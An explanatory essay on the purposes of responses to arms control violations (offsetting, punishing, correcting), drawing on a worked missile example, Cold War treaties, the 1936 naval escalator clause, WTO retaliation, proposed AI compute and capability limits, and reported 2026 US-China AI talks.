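# Offsetting and punitive purposes of responses to arms control violations

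## What a response to a treaty violation can be meant to do

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to limit or give up some military capability. Most such agreements have no court or police force to enforce them, so when one party breaks its promise, the others have to decide how to respond. Since the early Cold War, governments have tried diplomatic protest, trade sanctions, new weapons programmes and, occasionally, withdrawal from the agreement. A government may want to offset the advantage the violator gained, or to punish the violator in order to discourage future violations, and a measure that serves one of these purposes well can be nearly useless for the other.

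### Twenty missiles too many

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each, and A's satellites later show 120 in B's silos.

An *offsetting response* is meant to cancel the advantage B gained, so that A is no worse off. A could simply build 20 more missiles, which would bring both sides to 120. It could also keep its missile count at 100 and make B's extra 20 less useful, by hardening its own silos or moving some of its missiles to submarines that B cannot find. The response has worked once A's planners conclude that B can do no more harm than it could when both sides held 100, even though B still has the extra missiles and the treaty limit no longer holds.

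A *punitive response* is meant to leave B worse off than if it had complied, and so to deter B and other states from future violations. A might build 60 missiles, turning B's lead of 20 into a deficit of 40. Or it might close its market to B's exports, which would cost B much more than 20 missiles are worth. The response succeeds if states cheat less in later years, which is much harder to observe than a military balance. If a decade passes without another violation, the penalty may have deterred B, or B may not have wanted to cheat again anyway.

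A *corrective response* is a measure meant to make B stop or undo the violation, and A lifts it when B does. A could suspend a trade agreement and promise to resume it on the day inspectors confirm that B has scrapped 20 missiles. A then judges the result by counting the missiles left in B's silos. A must be able to remove the pressure, and B must believe that A will, since otherwise scrapping the missiles gains B nothing. Rewards can partly serve the same purpose. The 1994 Agreed Framework offered North Korea fuel oil and new reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, the United States negotiated the deal with an eye to restoring North Korea's full compliance with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

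The word "restore" can mislead here because it is used for two different purposes. Fred Iklé, the American strategist whose 1961 essay Roberts revisits, distinguished "restorative" military measures from punitive ones, and by restorative he meant offsetting measures, which restore the military balance. Roberts writes mostly of restoring *compliance*, which is correction and which only the violator can do, whereas the responding state can restore the balance without the violator's cooperation.

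The three aims also interfere with one another. If A builds 20 missiles to match B's, B has another reason to keep its own 20, unless A offers to scrap its additions in exchange. If A builds 60 as a penalty, B may build more in reply, and A may end up less secure than if it had stopped at 20. If B corrects the violation by scrapping its illegal missiles after three years, it has wasted the money it spent on them, but it keeps whatever it gained in the meantime, such as a concession that A made in a crisis because it had fewer missiles.

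### How to tell which purpose a measure serves

Governments rarely announce a single purpose for a response, and when they do, the announcement is weak evidence, because it is easy to claim that a measure will restore the balance, punish the violator or bring it back into compliance. The design of the measure is better evidence. For example, A might place an embargo on B after the 120 missiles are discovered. If A bans only the guidance parts that the extra missiles need to fly, the embargo is an offset. If A bans all trade until the missiles are gone, it is a corrective measure. If A bans all trade for five years whatever B does with the missiles, the purpose is almost certainly punishment.

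The size of a response is the most visible clue to its purpose. An offset should be about as large as the violator's gain, and a government that goes well beyond that either has misjudged the gain or wants to punish. The size of a corrective measure has no fixed relation to the gain. It has to hurt the violator enough, or offer it enough, to change its mind, and that depends on how much the violator wants to keep what it has.

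The purposes also differ in timing. An offset loses value with every month of delay, since B keeps its advantage until A's new missiles are ready. A penalty can come late and still deter, provided that B and the other states watching connect it with the breach. Corrective pressure has to last as long as the violation does, so it is hard to sustain against a patient violator.

The conditions for ending a measure are probably the best evidence of its purpose. A corrective measure ends when the violator complies. An offset can end then too, because there is nothing left to offset. A penalty that ended as soon as the violator complied would be a poor one, because a state could cheat until it was caught and then return to the treaty having lost little. Governments do change the conditions midway, so a measure's purpose can change. Corrective sanctions that stay in place after the violator has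 complied have become a punishment, whatever purpose the government originally declared.

The choice of response also depends on the violation's *military significance*, which is how far it changes what the two sides could do to each other, as distinct from whether it breaks the text of the treaty. Twenty missiles over the limit might matter a good deal if the ceiling is 100, but almost certainly would not if it is 2,000. Roberts notes that this distinction became important in the Cold War, when the United States had to separate militarily significant Soviet cheating from violations that cast doubt on the honesty of the Soviet leaders but left American security largely unchanged. A violation of little military significance leaves almost nothing to offset, but it may still be worth correcting or punishing if the injured state fears that tolerating a small breach will lead to a large one.

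### Allies and opinion at home

A response can be aimed at states other than the violator, for example to reassure an ally. Suppose that A has promised to defend a third state, C, which lies within range of B's missiles. C's government will want to know whether A takes the 20 extra missiles seriously. A may then choose a response that C can see, such as missiles stationed on C's territory, even if submarines out of C's sight would offset B's gain more efficiently.

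Failure to reassure an ally can produce a second proliferator. Writing about the illegal weapons programmes of Iraq and North Korea, Roberts argued that the United States, as the guarantor of security in both regions, could not risk letting small states with such weapons call its guarantees into question. He also expected a nuclear-armed North Korea to revive South Korean interest in a bomb. But a response will reassure allies only if they believe that the violation happened, and Roberts found many of them unconvinced by American evidence. He traced part of the doubt to the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused Moscow and forces allied with it of waging chemical and biological warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The administration had failed to win support for these allegations. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about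 evidence than to join in punitive measures.

Leaders also respond to violations because their own voters and legislators expect it. In the United States, according to Roberts, the Cold War debate over compliance was dominated by people who thought arms control a dangerous delusion and people who suspected that every allegation of a violation was made in bad faith, and the Clinton administration's policies toward Iraq and North Korea later also became a subject of partisan competition. A president therefore has reason to prefer a response that is quick and easy to describe on television, even if it does little about the violation itself. A president who does nothing may lose the Senate vote on the next treaty.

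Reassuring allies and winning domestic support are both legitimate purposes, since alliances depend on confidence and democracies need public support to sustain a costly response. But governments seldom say that they built a weapon to reassure an ally or a senator, so an observer who relies on the official reasons may judge a measure a failure when it did what the government wanted. An observer may also judge a measure a success because it is popular at home and welcome abroad, even though the violator keeps everything it gained.

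### The ABM Treaty and SALT II

Much of the evidence on how these purposes work in practice comes from two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, because a side with a good defence might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. The treaty prohibited a defence of the whole national territory and allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, which a 1974 protocol cut to one site. It also required each side to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland could help guide interceptors over a wide area.

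SALT II, the treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited offensive weapons. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981, with lower limits within that total for missiles carrying several warheads. Each side could introduce only one new type of intercontinental missile. Neither could encrypt the data its missiles transmitted during test flights if doing so would impede verification.

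The ABM Treaty was in force from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. SALT II never entered into force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering it, and the Senate never voted on it. Both governments said they would keep to its limits anyway, and the United States did so until 1986, when the Reagan administration abandoned them, citing Soviet violations. An American president could therefore exceed the SALT II ceilings in response to a breach by changing policy, while a response that broke the ABM Treaty's limits raised questions of treaty law.

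### Limits on AI training

Proposals for arms control in artificial intelligence usually involve one of two kinds of ceiling. One is a *compute limit*, an agreed ceiling on the computation used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Outsiders can estimate the count by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that rate for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Some domestic law already uses such figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer but does not forbid the training.

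A *capability limit* is an agreed ceiling on what an AI model may be able to do, judged by tests rather than by the computation used. For example, states might agree not to build a model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. This is closer to what governments fear than a compute limit, which is only a proxy and becomes less accurate as better training methods draw more ability from the same number of operations. But tests are much easier to dispute than counts, because the result can depend on the tools and time that the testers allow the model. A developer also may not know that a model exceeds the limit until after training it, whereas a state in the missile case would know that it was building the extra 20.

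### Where the US-Chinese talks stand

No binding agreement between the United States and China on either kind of limit had become public by early December 2026, so anyone asking how a state should respond to a breach has to reason from proposals, measurements of AI systems and older arms control cases.

The US and Chinese governments have held talks on AI before. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV carried in 水母网, traces them to an agreement between the two presidents in 2023 and a first session in Geneva in May 2024. At a meeting in Lima that November, the presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new government dialogue. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that the countries had just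 held their "first" AI dialogue, presumably the first under Trump. At their Washington summit that week, the leaders agreed to continue it and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November.

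The results were modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and said the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The leaders met there on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That report mentions no separate session of the dialogue, and the summit itself may have served as the November exchange.

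The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that China's foreign ministry had named no specific restrictions on military systems, and that no rules or method of checking them had appeared. When Udinmwen (2026) wrote about the understanding on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how it would work.

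Trump's own remarks on regulating AI were mixed. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). After the meeting he told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. He also told NBC that both men favoured at least minimal guardrails. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reported that when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, which would make up most of any FLOP ceiling or list of forbidden capabilities.

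Two other measures from the same weeks could be mistaken for agreed limits. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported that two Chinese ministries objected. The rules may slow Chinese training runs, but the United States imposed them unilaterally, and they do not enforce any promise China has made. On 3 December the White House met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to set dates for implementing their accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary and domestic, and China is not a party to it.

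## How an offsetting response works

No binding limit on AI is in force, so the evidence on how a state can cancel a violator's gain comes from older agreements on missiles, nuclear tests, warships and trade. The injured state first has to estimate what the violator gained, and a mistake in that estimate affects every later step. It then decides whether the gain matters. If it does, the state chooses a measure that removes the gain, carries it out before the violator can use the gain, and stops once the gain is cancelled.

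### Measuring the gain

Military planners judge the gain from a violation by what the forbidden weapons could do rather than by their number. For nuclear forces, planners often ask how many of their own weapons would survive a surprise attack, since only the survivors could retaliate. The Senate's 1992 report on START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range forces, used a model to compare surviving forces with and without violations, according to *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005). Hafemeister had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

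In the example of the two states with a limit of 100 missiles each, suppose that every missile sits in a silo and carries one warhead, and that each of B's missiles has a 60% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If B fires 100 missiles at A's 100 silos, 40 of A's missiles survive on average. With 120 missiles, B can aim a second one at 20 of the silos. Each of those 20 survives with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so A can expect 80 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.16 ≈ 35 survivors. B's 20 extra missiles therefore reduce A's expected surviving force by about five, which A can make up for in several ways.

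| Situation | A's surviving missiles |
|---|---|
| Both sides have 100 missiles | 40 |
| B has 120 and A does nothing | 35 |
| A builds 8 more missiles in silos | 40 |
| A builds 20 more missiles in silos | 48 |
| A moves 14 of its 100 missiles to submarines B cannot find | 40 |
| A hardens its silos, cutting B's chance of a kill to 55% | 40 |

By this measure, eight new missiles would be enough to offset B's 20, and building 20 would more than offset them. But this result depends heavily on the 60% chance of a kill. If the chance were 90%, the breach would reduce A's survivors from ten to about eight, a smaller loss in missiles but a larger share of those A would otherwise have left. A's planners will know B's accuracy only roughly, so even with an exact count of B's silos, they can only estimate a range for B's gain from the breach.

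### Deciding whether the gain matters

Few real violations are as large as B's. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and a 1993 presidential report listed six Soviet violations. For example, the Soviets had left two SS-12 missiles at a base that should have had none, and for ten days in March 1990 they refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory at Votkinsk. Hafemeister judged that none of the six was militarily significant and attributed most of them to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles that could carry 3,154 warheads.

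Even a hidden stock of Soviet missiles might not have mattered much. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, told the Senate in January 1988 that the INF Treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had hidden nothing. But he said that without flight tests, they would come to doubt that the hidden missiles worked (Belcher, 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). Nitze also pointed out that nothing in the treaty stopped the Soviets from aiming their long-range missiles at the same targets in Western Europe, although he thought this a waste of expensive weapons. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told the same Senate committee that the Soviets could hide one weapon or several, but not an effective military force (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

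Other analysts applied the test of military significance and reached a different conclusion. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* maintained that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile and the Krasnoyarsk radar as the most serious examples. Hafemeister called the radar a clear-cut violation of the ABM Treaty but thought it had no military significance, because it could do little to help shoot down American missiles. Such disagreements are usually partly about timing. A large radar may be of little use by itself, but it takes years to build, so a government that waits for the interceptors to appear before calling the radar significant loses much of its warning time.

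The decision is therefore partly political, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes. Analysts refine the data, and political leaders then judge whether an ambiguous activity creates an unacceptable risk. If a violation continues, the injured state might change its own forces just to register an objection. If the violation creates a new threat, the state might change its forces to offset the violator's gains. In an extreme case, it might leave the treaty and deploy whatever it thinks it needs.

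### Matching the weapon or blunting it

A state can offset a violation by acquiring more weapons of the same kind or by reducing what the violator's weapons can do. In the table, the new silos match B's missiles, while the submarines and the hardening make those missiles less effective.

In 1979, NATO responded to the Soviet SS-20 missile mostly by matching it, although the Soviet Union had broken no treaty by deploying it. The alliance decided to deploy comparable American missiles in Europe while negotiating limits on both sides' missiles. The first American missiles arrived only in late 1983, years after the SS-20s had entered service. But the American missiles gave the United States something to trade, and the INF Treaty later removed both sides' missiles. Blunting usually gives A nothing similar to trade, since A has little reason to offer to soften its silos again.

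A can often blunt the effect of a violation without exceeding the treaty limits itself. If A moves 14 missiles to submarines, it still has 100. A also adds nothing to the threat B faces, so B has less reason to build more. Missile defences were an exception. The ABM Treaty restricted them from 1972, so the superpowers could not freely use interceptors to offset a breach of their limits on offensive missiles.

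An injured state may also rule out matching a violation because it does not want the weapon. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, written in 2010 for the New START debate, distinguishes this breach from routine disputes and cites it as a reminder of why verification matters. The United States had already renounced biological weapons, and having more anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, so any offset had to consist of vaccines, detectors and protective equipment.

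The choice also affects how easily A can end its response. If B complies, A can lower the alert level of its bombers in a day, but it cannot easily recover the cost of a new missile force, and the officers and companies that depend on that force will argue for keeping it. An offset that outlasts the violation gives A an advantage, which B may try to cancel.

### Nitze's standard of effective verification

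During the INF hearings, Nitze defined verification as effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation of the limits early enough to "respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" of it. Hafemeister takes this wording from the Senate's 1992 START report. Nitze had used a looser version in a December 1987 address to the National Press Club, which is preserved in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). That version called for detecting significant violations "in time to respond as necessary", without specifying the purpose of the response.

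The wording from the hearings implies that a response is meant to offset the violation. A response that denies the violator the benefit of its violation leaves it with no more than it would have had by complying. The definition does not require the violator to end up worse off or to give up the forbidden weapons. Other official descriptions, from that period and since, give responses the same purpose. A Reagan White House paper on the treaty, held by the Reagan Library, promised timely assessment so that the United States could "compensate for any risk" to its security, and the Congressional Research Service speaks of detecting violations in time to respond and offset the threat. In *Arms inspection*, Finkelstein (1962) had given inspection a wider role, in which detection lets the victim seek redress and the prospect of reprisals deters the violator. Nitze expected the ability to detect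 and respond to deter violations, while Iklé had objected that restoring the balance does not deter, because a cheater who risks only its gain has little to lose.

Nitze's standard can be written as a condition on three periods. Let *d* be the time from the start of the violation until A detects it, *r* the time A then needs to decide on a response and make it work, and *u* the time from the start of the violation until B can use what it has built. A meets the standard if

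*d* + *r* ≤ *u*.

If the sum is larger than *u*, the difference is the *response lag*, during which B has an advantage that A has not yet offset. Suppose B needs 36 months to build its 20 missiles and bring them into service. If A detects the work after 12 months and needs 30 months to respond with new silos, the response lag is six months. If A can instead fit spare warheads to its existing missiles in six months, it can detect the work as late as month 30 and still avoid a lag. A government can therefore meet the standard by spending on satellites and inspectors, or by preparing a faster response.

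Restricting the standard to militarily significant violations also makes it easier to meet, because larger violations are easier to find. New START allowed American inspectors to count the warheads on up to ten Russian missiles a year. If 5% of the missiles carried illegal extra warheads, and inspectors chose missiles at random and always recognised a violation, the chance of finding at least one violation in ten inspections would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If 20% of the missiles carried extra warheads, the chance would be 89%. But the U.S. Senate report pointed out that a single wrong count might be a mistake, and inspectors would need several before they could infer systematic cheating.

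The standard is little help with small violations. Secretary of State James Baker repeated it in the 1992 hearings on START but added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk to American security. Such violations give a state little to offset, so Baker must have wanted the information for another purpose, such as early warning or judging the other side's intentions. A 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that verification deterred significant secret violations but did little to stop a state from stretching a limit slightly to test the other side's response. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* adds that what counts as adequate verification is ultimately a subjective judgement.

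### Offsets prepared in advance

A state can shorten the response lag most reliably by preparing its response before anyone has cheated. The best-known *hedge* of this kind is the set of safeguards that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff attached to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Chiefs had recently been caught unprepared. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union ended an informal pause in testing with a long series of atmospheric tests. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not begin its own atmospheric series until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets.

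The Chiefs therefore agreed to support the treaty only if the United States committed to continuing an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintaining modern weapons laboratories that could keep good scientists, staying ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and improving its ability to detect Soviet violations. The Kennedy administration accepted these conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

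Readiness to test in the atmosphere was strictly a hedge, and the United States maintained facilities for it at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific for decades. The laboratories preserved the skills needed for a quick response, and better detection allowed a response to begin sooner. But the underground programme went ahead whatever the Soviet Union did, so it served more to win the support of the military and doubtful senators than to answer cheating. The United States eventually carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. A hedge costs money every year even if no violation occurs, and a government can use the risk of cheating to justify programmes that it wanted anyway.

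The United States had a more flexible hedge against Russian violations of New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout", partly because American submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia added. He considered any gain from cheating mainly political, but said the United States could still respond militarily by raising the alert levels of its submarines and bombers and loading stored warheads onto submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also wanted the president to certify each year that the United States would have timely warning of any Russian preparation to break out. It wanted him to report how the United States would "redress the impact" of Russian actions that threatened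 American interests.

The weakness of a hedge against cheating is that it can also be used to cheat. The warheads that the United States stored in case Russia cheated would also have let it quickly exceed the New START limit itself, and Russian planners had to allow for that. The treaty has since expired. Russia offered to keep to its numerical limits for a year after 5 February 2026, and President Trump said that sounded good to him, but he apparently gave no formal answer before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States still has the stored warheads, but loading them would no longer be a response to a violation.

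### The escalator clause of 1936

A state may have an offset ready but no legal right to use it. The London Naval Treaty of 1936, between Britain, the United States and France, dealt with this problem through an "escalator clause". The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons, but Japan had walked out of the negotiations and was not bound by this limit. The clause allowed the parties to exceed the treaty's limits if a state outside the treaty built a ship that did not conform to them. A party first had to notify the others, say exactly what departure it proposed and why, and consult with them to keep the departures as small as possible. It could then exceed the limits as far as it considered necessary for its security.

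By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building battleships above the limit. In February the three governments asked Japan to assure them that it was not, and Japan refused. The governments invoked the clause at the end of March and signed a protocol on 30 June raising the limit to 45,000 tons.

Japan had never joined the 1936 treaty, and its obligations under earlier naval treaties had ended in 1936, so it had broken no promise to the three powers. The clause still made sense as an offset, because a 60,000-ton battleship is equally dangerous to its opponents whether or not its owner promised not to build it. A punitive response would have been much harder to justify.

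The clause worked legally, but the three governments used it to offset a much smaller ship than the one Japan was building. The Japanese battleship *Yamato*, under construction in secret since November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, while the new limit held Western battleships to 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The response also came late. *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and *Iowa*, the first American battleship designed to the new limit, followed in February 1943. Aircraft carriers had by then made battleships less important, and American carrier aircraft, rather than the larger battleships the clause allowed, sank *Yamato* in 1945.

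### Equivalence in trade law

The Los Angeles Times' *No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say* reported that Max Kampelman, the chief American arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that any Soviet cheating should meet a "commensurate" American response. Kampelman did not have to say how to calculate such a response, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) has had to. If a member loses a trade dispute and does not change the offending measure, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. Article 22 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules requires the level of retaliation to be "equivalent" to the harm, and arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree.

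The first such arbitration concerned the European Communities' rules on banana imports, which favoured bananas from former European colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific over Latin American fruit, much of which American companies traded. The United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year. To find the equivalent level, the arbitrators compared actual trade with what it would have been under lawful European rules, and they had to choose one of several possible lawful sets of rules for the comparison. They refused to count American goods, such as fertiliser, that Latin American growers would have bought if they had sold more bananas. In April 1999 they set the figure at $191.4 million a year, a little over a third of the American claim.

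The arbitrators agreed with the United States that retaliation is meant to induce compliance, since WTO rules make it temporary and require the winner to stop once the loser complies. But they found that this purpose did not justify retaliation beyond an equivalent offset, and that nothing in Article 22 supported punitive countermeasures.

Trade scholars have disagreed about which of the two matters more. Judith Hippler Bello, a former American trade official, argued in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1996 that a WTO member could in effect choose between complying, offering compensation and accepting retaliation. John Jackson replied in the same journal the next year that a losing member is legally obliged to comply and cannot choose compensation or retaliation instead. Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes supported Bello's side with an economic argument in 2002. If retaliation equals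 the harm, a government will break a rule only when it gains more from the breach than the other side loses. A heavier penalty would also deter these breaches, which Schwartz and Sykes thought should sometimes happen.

The rebalancing view does not fit WTO retaliation well. A tariff on European handbags does not repay an American banana trader. The WTO also does not normally allow retaliation for harm done before the deadline for compliance, so Europe faced no penalty for the years it kept the disputed system while the case went on. Holger Spamann argued in 2006, in *The Myth of "Rebalancing" Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, that the arbitrators' comparisons of trade flows did not really restore a balance between the parties. But the compliance view cannot easily explain the ceiling on retaliation, because the pressure needed to change a government's mind need not equal the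 harm. Under separate WTO rules on prohibited subsidies, which call for "appropriate" countermeasures, arbitrators in 2003 let Brazil set countermeasures 20% above the amount of Canada's aircraft subsidy to induce compliance, because Canada had said it would not withdraw the subsidy.

An arms control version of this system would lack a common unit of value and a final arbiter. WTO arbitrators can express a banana quota and a tariff on handbags in the same currency, but no common unit covers a radar, a missile and a secret laboratory. The parties to a WTO dispute also accept the arbitrators' decision as final. The CIA's *SALT II* paper on verification noted that the treaty had "no impartial judge with compulsory jurisdiction", so each superpower would have decided for itself what response was equivalent to a violation.

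### Where offsetting fails

An injured state may be unable to measure the gain even roughly. During the INF debate, the Soviet Union declared about 650 medium-range missiles, while Senator Jesse Helms said that classified data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) pointed to as many as 300 more. If these were SS-20s with three warheads each, the Soviet gain was between zero and 900 warheads. According to Hafemeister, the United States removed 856 warheads under the whole treaty, so an offset based on the high estimate would have reversed the entire American reduction. The New York City Tribune also reported, citing unnamed sources, that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the DIA's director to lower his figure.

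A violator can gain an advantage years before the other side offsets it, even when the advantage is easy to measure. The Obama administration began raising concerns with Moscow about a prohibited Russian cruise missile in 2013, and a special meeting of the INF Treaty's compliance commission in November 2016 made no progress. By 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions with the missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, it had no comparable missile in service. It could have begun a weapons programme earlier, while it was still protesting and negotiating, but doing so might have ended any chance that Russia would comply.

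Offsetting also fails when a state overestimates the other side's gain, because matching the estimate gives the responding state a real advantage. Suppose that A and B each overestimate the other's excess by half and match what they think they see. B's 20 extra missiles look like 30 to A, which builds 30. These look like 45 to B, which raises its own excess to 45, and A then sees about 68. The numbers grow without limit even though neither government wants to get ahead. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By the time satellites showed that it had only a handful, a large American build-up was under way. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the White House, wrote in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that Soviet developments had matched each American advance and that each country was running "an arms race with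 itself".

Suspicion about motives, like a wrong count, can strengthen the violator's case for keeping its weapon, even when an offset is only being studied. After Russia's cruise missile violation, Congress asked what it would cost to turn existing systems, including the missile-defence interceptor deployed in Romania, into medium-range missiles. An analysis published by Russia Matters predicted that Russian analysts would take the request as proof that the United States could use its defence sites in Europe for attack, as they already feared.

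Finally, some violations damage trust without changing the balance. *Great strategic debate*, an article in *Foreign Policy*, concluded that cheating had brought no significant advantages under several Cold War agreements but that deep distrust made the agreements less useful. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* complained that the Soviets had enjoyed the gains of their violations without any offsetting losses. If those gains were negligible, a correctly sized offset would have been negligible too, and it would not have satisfied people who objected mainly to the cheating itself.

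In early 1990 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had quietly transferred 72 SS-23 missiles, a type banned by the INF Treaty, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. The American government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. But as the Warsaw Pact collapsed, the governments that now owned the missiles were leaving Soviet control, so there was almost no military advantage to offset. The Bush administration pressed the new owners to destroy the missiles and told the Senate that delaying START in the meantime was not in American interests.

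## How a punitive response works and how large a penalty must be

Iklé objected in 1960 that a violator who expects only an offset has little to lose. Americans who wanted tougher responses to Soviet violations were still quoting him in the late 1980s.

### Iklé's argument

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state from cheating unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He examined four possible consequences: world opinion might turn against the violator, or the injured country might react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go beyond restoring it.

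Iklé brought the argument to a wider audience in his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" The main arms control proposal at the time was a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about detecting violations. Iklé pointed out that a state that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" its rivals' reaction.

According to Roberts, Iklé doubted that world opinion would do a violator much harm, because public memory is short. He thought economic and political sanctions had some use but would affect cautious governments more than adventurous ones. He also thought injured states would find it hard to keep sanctions going, since a government's long-term plans may matter more to it than a breach it can no longer prevent. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could exploit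 their weaknesses. Iklé concluded that sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures.

Military measures that only restored the balance would not deter much either. Iklé described the cheat's view of this situation as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the missile example, B gains an advantage if A never finds the 20 extra missiles, or finds them and does nothing. If A finds and offsets them, the two sides are level again.

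Deterrence therefore required more than restoration, though Iklé did not have a fixed fine in mind. He argued that a violation should change how the injured states see the violator, because it dispels their doubts about its aggressive intentions, and that they should then stop relying on negotiated limits and spend more on their own forces. A government thinking of cheating would have to weigh a short-term gain against the chance of falling behind in the long run. This threat is easier to believe than a fine, because a government that has just decided its rival is dangerous has its own reasons to rearm.

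Iklé wrote that those punishing a violation must themselves be ready to make a "double sacrifice", accepting a heavier economic burden for defence and the risk of a faster arms race. Roberts describes him as clearly pessimistic about such a programme's chances in the Cold War. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, later shared Iklé's view that violations must carry a penalty.

### The size of the penalty

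A simple model, which is not Iklé's own, shows how large a penalty his argument requires. The model and its numbers are only illustrative. Let *G* be the value to B of the advantage it gains by cheating, *p* the chance that A detects the violation, and *q* the chance that A responds to a violation it has detected. Let *a* be the share of *G* that B keeps because of the response lag, and *F* the penalty that A imposes in addition to an offset.

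B keeps all of *G* if A fails to detect the violation or fails to respond, which happens with probability 1 − *pq*. With probability *pq*, A does respond, and B keeps only *aG* and pays *F*. On average, cheating therefore brings B

(1 − *pq*)*G* + *pq*(*aG* − *F*).

If complying brings B neither a gain nor a loss, A deters B when this sum is below zero, which means that

*F* > [(1 − *pq*)/*pq* + *a*] × *G*.

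Suppose A has an 80% chance of detecting the extra missiles and a 50% chance of responding if it does, and its offset takes effect at once, so *a* is zero. The penalty must then exceed 1.5*G*. If B's government values the advantage at $10 billion, it must expect a response to cost it more than $15 billion on top of the lost advantage. If both chances are 90%, a penalty of about 0.23*G*, or $2.3 billion, is enough.

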